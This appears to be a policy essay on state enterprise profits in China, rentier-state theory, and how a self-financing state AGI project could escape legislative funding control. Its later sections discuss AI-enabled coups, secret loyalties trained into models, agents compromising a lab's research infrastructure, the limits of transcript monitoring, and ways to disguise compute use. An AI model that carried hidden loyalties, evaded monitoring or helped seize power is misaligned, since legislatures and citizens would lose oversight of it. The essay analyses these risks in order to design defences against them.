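In November 2013 the party's leaders promised to raise the share of state capital income going to public finance to 30% by 2020. If they meant the share of profit that enterprises pay, they missed the target, since even the tobacco monopoly still paid only 25% in 2020. But the wording could also mean the share of the state capital budget transferred to the general budget, which the finance ministry had raised to 28% by 2019.

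That second share matters because most of the money used to go back to state enterprises. In 2014 the central government moved only about 18 billion of its 141 billion yuan into the general budget. Most of the rest went back to the enterprises for new capital, restructuring and subsidies. Each enterprise could therefore gain by paying in as little as possible and asking for some of what the others had paid.

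### The increase of 2025

The government finally raised the rates substantially because it was short of money, with tax revenue growing slowly and land sales falling. Central enterprises handed over 375.08 billion yuan of profit ($54.3 billion) in 2025, nearly 79% more than the year before (Wang, 2026, *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt*). The tobacco monopoly alone paid about 99.7 billion yuan.

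More of the money now leaves the state companies. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) shows that 240 billion yuan of the central government's 390 billion went into the general budget, while the state capital budget spent about 130 billion. The ministry planned to transfer 250 billion to the general budget in 2026. According to the Chinese text, 财政部's *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026), it expected income to fall slightly because profits had fallen, and wanted to give central enterprises more new capital and raise the rates again.

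Central income was 84.8% higher in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China’s State Capital Budget Revenue Jumps 40% as SOE Remittances Rise* (2026). The increase is probably due to timing, since the higher rates only took effect partway through 2025.

Provinces are following the central government, and local income from state capital grew from about 94.7 billion yuan in 2015 to 464.4 billion in 2025, according to CCPIT's *SOEs return more profits to State* (2026). But a high rate brings in nothing from a company without profits to distribute. Shanghai charges up to 30%, but its finance bureau expected 33 of the city's 64 enterprises to pay nothing in 2026, mostly because of accumulated losses (上海市财政局's *关于上海市2026年市级国有资本经营预算（草案）的说明*).

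State enterprises still keep most of their profits. They earned 4.04 trillion yuan before tax in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's SOEs register 0.5 pct revenue growth in 2025* (2026). Central and local governments collected about 855 billion yuan that year, equal to roughly a fifth of those profits, and some of that came from selling assets.

### Whether spare cash led to bad investment

Economists usually measure overinvestment by estimating how much a company would normally invest, given its size, debt and growth prospects, and counting anything above that as excess. Scott Richardson developed a well-known version of this method in 2006, using about 58,000 yearly observations of American companies. Free cash flow, in his method, is the money left after a company maintains its assets and makes its expected new investments. He found that the average company overinvested about 20% of it,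 which suggests that private managers also waste some of their spare cash.

In China, Wei Minghai and Liu Jianhua studied listed state companies from 2001 to 2004 and found more overinvestment where cash dividends were low. In a larger study of about 100,000 Chinese firms between 2000 and 2007, however, Sai Ding, John Knight and Xiao Zhang found overinvestment under every kind of ownership. Spare cash explained it best in private firms. In state firms, they attributed it more to banks that lent without checking borrowers properly. Making enterprises pay dividends would do little to curb overinvestment if they could replace the money with easy loans.

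*State Capitalism vs Private Enterprise* (2021) reports that Chinese business groups rely much more on money from other companies in the same group than on outside capital. It found that private groups sent more capital to businesses with better prospects, while state groups sent more to those with worse prospects, partly to support large employers. This is better evidence for the World Bank's argument because it concerns how groups use money they control.

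郭 and 李 (2020), in *国有资本收益、利润转移与国企利润*, concluded that managers responded to dividend collection by moving profits to places where the state could not collect them. They compared listed state companies subject to the 2007 rules with companies that were not, using 6,665 yearly observations from 2003 to 2009. Return on equity at companies in the 10% group fell by about two percentage points relative to the others, a large drop given the sample average of 6.9%. Signs that managers were manipulating reported profits also increased, by an amount equal to about 2% of assets.

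The two-point estimate may be too high. The 10% group was mostly oil, power and coal companies, and in 2008 refiners and power stations faced high fuel costs while the government held down the prices they could charge. 郭 and 李 allowed for different trends across industries, but a steady trend can't account for one exceptionally bad year. They also noted that the big oil companies paid only about 10% of their net profit in 2012, when the official rate was 15%.

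### The case for letting them keep it

SASAC's chairman, Li Rongrong, defended the old policy in 2006, even as he announced that dividends would begin. State enterprises had been in difficulty, he said, so "we had to let them keep the profits for their own development" (China Daily (2006)). The policy made sense in the 1990s, when Chinese banks were burdened with bad loans, the stock market was small, and a company needed political approval to raise money there. Retained profits paid for new equipment and helped enterprises survive the reforms. The World Bank's economists agreed that this ready money might have made industrial expansion easier.

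The argument had weakened by the mid-2000s, when state enterprises were earning record profits and could borrow more easily than private firms. Their cash had also become a problem for the government's economic policy. A foreign commentary republished by China Daily (2006) pointed out that telling banks not to finance an unnecessary steel plant would not stop a company that could pay for the plant itself.

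The World Bank's economists made an exception for fast-growing technology companies, which often pay no dividend because reinvestment is the best use of their money. Microsoft began paying one only after it had accumulated $49 billion in cash. A state AGI project that still needed outside money would have a similar reason to keep its surplus. Its owner would need to review that decision regularly, because managers seldom say when they have run out of good investments.

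### Who commands the companies

Even when the government collected no dividends, the party's central Organization Department appointed the heads of about 50 of the most important enterprises, with final approval from the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. These executives had the rank of government ministers. SASAC appointed the heads of the other 100 or so.

In November 2004 the party used its power over appointments to give each of China's three largest telephone companies a new chief from one of the other two. The companies competed with each other and had shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and their parent companies paid the government no dividends.

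The party can also punish executives. Jiang Jiemin ran China National Petroleum Corporation, one of the most profitable state enterprises, until he became head of SASAC in March 2013. The party's discipline inspectors began investigating him within six months, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to 16 years in prison for corruption and other crimes. Rules published in 2020 also require an enterprise's party committee to discuss major decisions before the board makes them.

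The Chinese state therefore let its companies keep their profits while retaining authority over them. It lost some control over what they built, as happened with the steel plants, but it could replace anyone who built too many.

SASAC, the companies' legal owner, had much less power than the party's leaders. In 2007 China Eastern Airlines agreed to sell a 24% stake to Singapore Airlines and Singapore's state investment company. SASAC backed the sale and the State Council approved it, but Air China, a competitor that SASAC also owned, campaigned against it. That December Air China's chief became acting head of the airline regulator, and in January 2008 China Eastern's outside shareholders rejected the deal, with Air China voting against it. Naughton inferred that someone on the Politburo Standing Committee preferred Air China's plan. Managers could not defy the party's leaders, but they could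 bypass SASAC and lobby them directly, and their companies' growing profits made them more influential.

The legislature had the least power over these profits. Under 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国企业国有资产法* (2008), the law on enterprises' state assets, these assets belong to the whole people, but the State Council exercises ownership on their behalf. The National People's Congress (NPC) votes on the state capital budget each year and has never rejected a government budget. When the State Council raised the rates at which enterprises hand over profits in 2025, the NPC had already approved that year's budget, and central state capital income was 73.4% above the approved figure. Delegates approved the report on these results on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Report on China's central and local budgets* (2026). The World Bank's economists had hoped that NPC approval would reflect "the value judgment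 of the people", but sending dividends through the budget mainly gave the finance ministry more say over them.

### State money in Chinese AI companies

China has no single state AGI project, but public money reaches its AI companies in several ways. Government venture funds often invest early and gain a say in the company's decisions. Among Chinese AI companies that received both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 2026 the government also planned 800 billion yuan of "policy financial instruments", which buy stakes in strategic sectors including AI, according to Caixin's *China's 2026 Budget Signals a Historic Shift in Offloading Local Debt* (2026). State policy banks raise most of the money for such instruments by selling bonds, so it largely bypasses the general budget.

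A stake can give the state influence even if it brings in almost no income. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of China's leading AI developers.

State-owned China Telecom has trained its own large language models and could in principle pay for more from retained profits. Central telecoms enterprises handed over about 37.8 billion yuan in profits to the state in 2025. If they all paid the 35% rate, they kept about 70 billion yuan, or roughly $10 billion. That is less than a fifth of the $53 billion a year in outside money that the project in the earlier example needed in its middle case.

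The party could cover the rest with money from other state companies. When China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, the tobacco monopoly and China Mobile invested alongside the finance ministry. The $53 billion shortfall is almost as much as all the profit that central enterprises handed over in 2025, so paying it from the budget would take money from pensions, schools or other public spending. But the shortfall is only about 9% of what all state enterprises earned before tax. If the party told profitable enterprises to buy shares in an AGI project, the NPC would not have to vote on the money.

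The party would still command the project by choosing its managers. But the response to the 2007 rules suggests that these managers would hide some of their surplus if the state tried to collect it, and a new chief could be tempted to do the same. Party inspectors can detect bribery, but they would have as much trouble as any finance ministry in judging the project's research costs.

If a Chinese state AGI project kept its profits, the National People's Congress would lose little, whereas an American project that did the same would deprive Congress of a power over funding that it does use.

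## Whether income without taxes weakens accountability

Oil money has helped some state companies escape government control. It may also make governments less accountable to their citizens, because rulers who can live on oil sales have less need to collect taxes. Political scientists call a country funded this way a rentier state. Some writers on AI expect AI income to have the same effect in countries without oil.

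### Rents, taxes and rulers

A rent, in this theory, is income far above the cost of producing something. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, applying it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi tightened the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. Beblawi's version requires that the state receive the rent directly and that only a few people help produce it, while the majority distribute or spend it.

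A state AGI project would fit part of this definition, since a few thousand people could earn all its income. But many of its customers would probably be in its own country, and most of its revenue would pay for computers and staff, so only a small part would be rent.

The best-known part of the theory holds that a government with enough oil money taxes people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how it governs. Supporters point to the bargaining between European kings and parliaments. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who saw little sign of such bargaining in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

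Rulers can also use oil money to buy support through public jobs, subsidies and contracts. Some scholars think the oil boom of the 1970s helped prolong one-party rule in Mexico this way.

Governments with income from sources other than taxes can also spend it on soldiers and police. In the 1990s the government of the Republic of Congo used a surge in oil revenue to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. But such spending doesn't always keep a ruler in power. Iran's shah put much of his country's oil income into the military, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979.

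### Whether oil hinders democracy

Ross tested the theory using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. He estimated how these exports affected the score five years later, controlling for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the year and the country's earlier score.

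A country whose oil exports were worth about 45% of GDP, as in Kuwait or Nigeria, scored roughly 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of other minerals also lowered the score, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and pays little directly to the state. Oil lowered the score less in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

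Ross had more trouble showing why oil had this effect. Countries that relied more on taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Controlling for government consumption reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. Each explanation had some support, but most of oil's apparent effect remained unexplained. The effect of taxes also faded when Ross measured them two or three years earlier instead of one.

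Comparisons between countries can also mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Chile in many ways besides oil, and no list of statistical controls will capture them all. Researchers can reduce the problem with "fixed effects", which in practice compare each country with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

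In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study of changes within countries, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals, they found only eight in which democracy tended to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. A wider analysis of 163 countries also found no harm to democracy from oil.

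Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy changed over time. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies dominated the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate raised their share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference was fivefold when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person a year were counted as oil producers.

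Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had no comparison group. The oil producers among them became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much faster. An oil producer could therefore seem unharmed when compared only with its own past, even as it fell behind the rest of the world.

Andersen and Ross still found that oil income reduced democracy when they used fixed effects, but the size of the effect depended heavily on when they assumed it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They thought both figures were too low, because other studies had found that oil keeps dictatorships in power but has no average effect on democracies. They suspected that nationalisation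 was the cause but said they could not prove it.

Lall (2017) used statistical methods to fill gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data, and his results supported Andersen and Ross. The case against oil is therefore strongest for dictatorships that control the revenue themselves. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) describes the evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer as "robust". There is much less reason to expect new income to turn an established democracy into a dictatorship, although Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro may be an example.

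### Asking people to pay

Experiments can test the claim about taxes more directly. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent collectors door to door to register property owners and ask them for tax. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit. In the other neighbourhoods, owners still had to go to the tax office themselves. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), found that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

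People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured the effect an average of about eight months after the collectors' visits and saw no sign that it was fading.

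Residents who paid the tax were no more active than those who did not, but people on the new tax register were more active than people not on it. At the meetings, many residents demanded better services before they would pay. One complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Being asked for tax seems to have given residents something to bargain with. The effect might be weaker in countries where employers deduct tax from wages and people rarely think about it.

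*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) reports an experiment comparing reactions to taxes and windfalls among 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that depended heavily on money from the central government and natural resources. Some made a simulated tax payment and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard about the district's windfalls. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against the politicians in office. But when people learned how the government spent its money, both groups cared equally about misuse. Researchers who reran the analysis in 2022 reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's entry on the paper in a database of replications.

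Some recent research suggests that people care less about the source of public money than about how they expect the government to use it. Alvarado et al. (2024) examined this idea in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees. They found it easier to change people's sense of ownership over taxes than over the fees, but people who knew little about taxes felt less ownership of the revenue.

Paler's result suggests that publishing a state AGI project's accounts could partly substitute for taxation in leading people to hold officials accountable. People may object when officials waste money, even money that didn't come from their taxes, but only if they know about it.

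### Norway and Botswana

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. Its citizens were used to paying taxes, and they still pay some of the highest in the world because the government saves most of its oil income in a fund. Since 2001, a guideline has tied spending from the fund to its expected return, currently about 3% a year, and parliament votes on the spending. If oil has no average effect on existing democracies, Norway is less of an exception than people often think.

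Botswana is harder to explain because it has held competitive elections since independence despite its mineral wealth. It was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, and it found its first large diamond deposit the following year. By Ross's figures, its mineral exports were 35% of GDP in the mid-1990s, the highest share in the world. Scholars often credit older Tswana institutions, which let people criticise their chiefs at public meetings. The new government also gave mineral rights to the state instead of the tribes that held the land, so regions had less reason to fight over the diamonds.

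Diamond revenue may still have helped Botswana's rulers buy support. The same party governed from independence until 2024, when it lost an election during a slump in diamond sales. Diamonds may also be less harmful than oil, since Andersen and Ross cite research linking oil, but not other minerals, to fewer transitions to democracy.

Both countries had working institutions before the money arrived, and most of the money passed through the budget. The United States also has old institutions, but a self-financing AGI project would keep its money out of the budget.

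### The argument applied to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply the theory to whole economies in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect AI to replace workers, starting with junior staff and moving up. Companies and governments would then earn their income from AI and have little reason to educate, employ or support ordinary people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the Democratic Republic of Congo as a warning, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite enormous mineral wealth.

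Congo is a questionable comparison, because its government is poor too and the country has been through two major wars. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia fit the theory of the rentier state much better, and their governments spend heavily on schools, health care and public jobs for their citizens. People there lack political power more than money. A government funded by AI income might also treat its citizens generously, but they would have little recourse if it stopped.

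*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI produced most of the income that governments tax, rulers would lose less by ignoring voters or cutting back civil liberties. AI could also replace many of the police and soldiers who can now refuse an order. Elections might continue but have less influence over what governments do.

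Taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income would not solve this problem, in their view. It could prevent poverty, but the state would support its citizens and no longer rely on them for revenue, which would give politicians more power over them.

One answer is that politicians in a democracy need votes more than they need any particular person's taxes. About 40% of American households pay no federal income tax in a typical year, and politicians still court many of them, especially retired people. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore it, defending money they regarded as theirs even though they paid no state income tax. But this answer assumes that rulers will keep holding fair elections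 and obeying the results, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Another answer is that AI could widen the ordinary tax base. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects AI to displace some workers but make others more productive, and to create new markets. Wages, profits and sales could then grow, along with the taxes on them. A 10% rise in federal receipts would bring in about $520 billion a year, nearly eight times the AGI project's $68 billion in sales in the earlier example. Ordinary taxes would then matter more to the government than the project's income.

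The outcome depends on how workers and owners divide the gains. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

*(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))*

Suppose ε, which measures how strongly taxable labour income responds to tax, is 1. If owners of capital receive 40% of national income (α = 0.4), labour taxes can raise at most 37.5% of GDP. If AI increases the owners' share to 80% (α = 0.8), the limit falls to 16.7%. The economy would then have to grow to 2.25 times its original size before labour taxes could raise as much money as before. With less growth, the government would have to make up the difference from other sources.

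Irwin and colleagues suggest a token tax, a surcharge on the small units of text that a model processes. At a rate of 10%, a provider that charged $1 for using its model would owe the government 10 cents. Each country would tax its own people's use of AI, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. The cloud companies that run the models would check the providers' figures. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax might discourage innovation and that the leading AI countries could block it. They also wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which makes the rentier comparison look stronger than it is.

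Only final consumers would pay the tax, not businesses that used AI to make something else. If a quarter of the AGI project's $68 billion in sales went to final consumers, a 10% tax would raise $1.7 billion. The tax might preserve some of the political effect of taxation if people saw the charge on their bills, though it would not make governments need workers again. It would also give Congress some money to appropriate even if a state project kept the rest of its revenue.

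### How large the project would have to be

Federal receipts were about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, and more than four fifths came from individual income and payroll taxes. The AGI project's $68 billion in sales would equal about 1.3% of those receipts, and its $17 billion surplus about 0.3%.

Rentier-state theory has no agreed threshold for how much of a state's revenue must come from rents, but Ross notes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other oil producers have at times drawn more than half of their revenue from oil. The table holds total federal income at $5.2 trillion while the project's surplus replaces some taxes.

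| Share of federal income from the project | Yearly surplus | Sales needed at a 25% surplus | Multiple of the project's $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $520 billion | $2.1 trillion | 31 |
| 25% | $1.3 trillion | $5.2 trillion | 76 |
| 50% | $2.6 trillion | $10.4 trillion | 153 |

To provide half of federal income, the project would need sales equal to about a third of the US economy. If its surplus were 40% of sales, $6.5 trillion in sales would be enough, but in either case the project would have nothing left for new computers. Any growth in federal receipts since 2025 would raise both sales figures. If the project supplied 10% of federal income, taxes might not fall at all, because the government could instead use the money to reduce its borrowing, which was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025.

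The AI industry as a whole could reach this scale sooner, but it would still have to grow enormously. If AI halved the $4.4 trillion that the government collects in individual income and payroll taxes, replacing the lost $2.2 trillion through the 21% corporate tax would require about $10.5 trillion of extra taxable profit, more than twice what all American companies earn now. Citizens could lose bargaining power as taxpayers even though Congress would still set the tax rate and vote on the spending.

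A single self-financing agency would leave Americans paying the same taxes, with the same reasons to complain about them, but Congress would lose its yearly vote on the agency's money. The Tennessee Valley Authority has funded itself for decades without making the United States a rentier state.

Buying support or paying for force takes far less money than replacing taxes. Robert Moses won allies just by choosing which brokers handled his authority's insurance. The FBI costs roughly $11 billion a year. A president who could freely spend the project's $17 billion surplus, and was willing to neglect its next model, could pay for a larger security force than that, even though the government would still get nearly all its income from taxes. Congress could reduce this danger with a charter that restricted the surplus to computing and research.

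## What changes when the product can do the agency's own work

A charter that restricted how the project spent its surplus would control only what the project bought. An oil company has to sell oil before it can pay an engineer or a guard, but an AGI project could use its models directly for research, software, legal drafting or administration. This work involves no sale, so a remittance based on profit would give the Treasury nothing from it.

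A product that can do the agency's own work also weakens the legislature's yearly vote on funding. When a legislature refuses an appropriation, the agency can't pay wages or buy anything, and its work normally ends soon afterwards because its staff leave. Models need no wages, so they could keep working on computers the project already owned as long as the power stayed on. In the United States, the Antideficiency Act would stop the project from signing new contracts without money and from letting most of its staff work unpaid, but probably not from running software on its own machines with electricity it had already paid for.

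The project could also lend its models to other offices. If Congress cut the budget for White House lawyers, the president could have the models draft regulations instead. GAO decided in 1985 that the rule against augmentation generally stops agencies from lending each other employees for free, and it would probably treat models the same way. But, as with payment in goods, Congress could permit such loans with a short clause in the charter.

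### How much work models already do in AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most recent figures. In October, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

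The agents are much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models.

In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), put the figure at just over $600 in mid-August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found a similar growth rate. By October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. This measures effort rather than results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full workday.

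People still direct the work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

Anthropic estimated that in August its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how much of each kind of work AI did. The estimate therefore depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own work.

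METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance explained about 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

### A project that loses 88% of its budget

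Suppose a state project employs 2,000 researchers at an average cost of $400,000 a year, or $800 million in total. If each researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at market prices, for 250 working days a year, the project's internal AI use is worth $1.2 billion a year, 1.5 times what it spends on researchers.

The project would spend far less than that to do the work. OpenAI's figure uses list prices, and The Rundown AI notes that these don't show what OpenAI pays to run its agents. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue, which suggests the project's work would cost about $180 million. Most of that would go toward computers. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and building, lasts five years, and uses about $1,000 of electricity a year. The project could then do its internal work with 20,000 chips, which would cost $800 million to buy but only $20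 million a year to power.

Now suppose the project already owns the chips and the legislature cuts its $820 million budget for researchers and electricity to $100 million.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2,000 | 200 |
| Researchers' pay | $800 million | $80 million |
| Electricity | $20 million | $20 million |
| AI work at market prices | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
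| AI work per researcher per day | $2,400 | $24,000 |

The legislature has removed 90% of the researchers without reducing the AI work. Each remaining researcher would have to direct ten times as much AI work, but Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users already run up to $23,000 worth a day.

The project's output would still fall sharply, because AI work that sells for $1.2 billion is probably not worth that much to the project. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. By that measure, the project's AI work is about as useful as 800 of its researchers, whose pay comes to $320 million. Agents need correcting so often that 200 people could not check all of their work. An 88% cut would badly harm the project but might not stop it, and a legislature worried about one dangerous line of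 research would need to stop it.

### What the project would still have to buy

The example works only if the project owns its computers. If it rented them, as Anthropic mostly does, it would lose them when it stopped paying. A legislature that wants to keep control through funding might therefore prefer its project to rent on short leases, even if buying is cheaper. Long leases would bring back the problem of contracts that continue after the vote.

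Training a frontier model also takes far more computing than helping the project's researchers. A one-gigawatt data centre would use about $700 million of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A project with a $17 billion surplus could easily afford that, but it could not afford to spend $48 billion to $70 billion a year on new computers, as in the earlier example. Without outside money, it could keep using its existing models but would struggle to build much larger ones.

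Chips also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault destroyed a chip, a project would lose about 9% of its chips a year, and only about 12,500 of the 20,000 in the example would still work after five years. The project would have to buy replacements from a few suppliers, who want cash.

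However, better software could make up for the losses. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If the project's models could keep finding such improvements, a shrinking stock of chips might do more work each year. They might not, because developers made many of the past gains while running more and larger experiments.

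Officials could also restrict the project without changing its budget. It would need land, a grid connection and often a permit for its own generators. A local government or state regulator could refuse these, and a utility could disconnect the project if it did not pay. This control is strongest before the data centre opens, and would be weaker if the electricity came from a federal supplier such as TVA, whose directors the president can replace.

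### AI workers and the need for human cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a check that has limited even dictators. Anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to run the government, and both can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people who controlled the systems could take power and govern without anyone else's cooperation.

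The paper describes several ways to reach that position. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that the government or army later adopts. A small group could also keep exclusive access to models that are much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

This argument matters for the power of the purse because a budget cut takes effect through employees, who stop working when their pay stops. They may also object earlier, or tell the legislature what their agency is doing. A model would do these things only if someone had trained it to, and the project's managers would control the training.

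A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued in response to the paper that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and then hand it over, with few people left to keep the systems in check. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could keep the power for itself. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training for two weeks. Such incidents should worry a careful plotter, but the legislature would lose control whether the plotters or the AI systems ended up with power.

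The need for physical force is a bigger obstacle. A model can draft an arrest order, but a person still has to make the arrest, and armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. The argument is therefore much weaker for the next year or two than for a time when robots do much of an army's work.

Plotters would also face opponents with AI. Legislators, courts and journalists could use other companies' models to examine what the government was doing, unless the government had given its own project a monopoly. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups from the start.

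A president could weaken Congress without a coup by using the project's models to carry on a programme that Congress had refused to fund. No soldier would have to disobey the law. Today's AI agents could already do part of the programme's work.

### Controlling computing as well as money

If money no longer limits the work, a legislature could try to limit the agency's computing power. Most published proposals, however, would only require developers to disclose how they use their computing power. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI does, and how well it oversees its agents. OpenAI said in September that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI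 that improves itself.

Giving the legislature a vote on the project's internal computing goes further than any of these proposals. The idea is an inference from how appropriations work. A project with 100,000 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year. Its charter could forbid internal use without a yearly allotment, and Congress might then approve 300 million chip-hours for named kinds of research. If either chamber refused, internal work would have to stop, even if the project had plenty of cash. The allotment would need to expire each year because better software would let the project do more with the same number of hours.

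Congress would have to apply the limit to all internal work, not just to one model. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, its researchers used 59.2% less computing for Astra-class models in one group of training workloads, but their increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. A state project could also disguise internal work as a sale by selling access to a friendly company that did the research on its behalf.

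Congress could check for this if it could see the project's usage logs, but they would be enormous. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Its monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of the most serious. Legislators would need their own technical staff, and probably models from another developer, to find anything important. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more compact record, in which chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors could verify how it was trained.

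Legislators would also have difficulty getting access to the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the published version to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk staff have. None of these proposals offers legislators the same access, and a state project could also cite national security to withhold evidence, so Congress would have to use the charter to give itself a right to the full logs.

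Requiring approval before each large training run has had more support, at least for private companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. President Joe Biden's executive order the next month required only that companies report their largest runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

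A licence is a weak check when the president controls both the agency and the project. Congress could instead authorise one large training run at a time, so that each further run would need a new law. This is again an inference, but the approach would be practical because a developer does few runs that large. It would not cover improvements the project made through many smaller experiments.

Congress would also have trouble enforcing any of these limits itself. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove that official. GAO could therefore read the project's logs and report that the project had exceeded its allotment, but could not order anyone to switch off the computers. Congress would have to rely on a court order, or on an official whom the president could probably dismiss.
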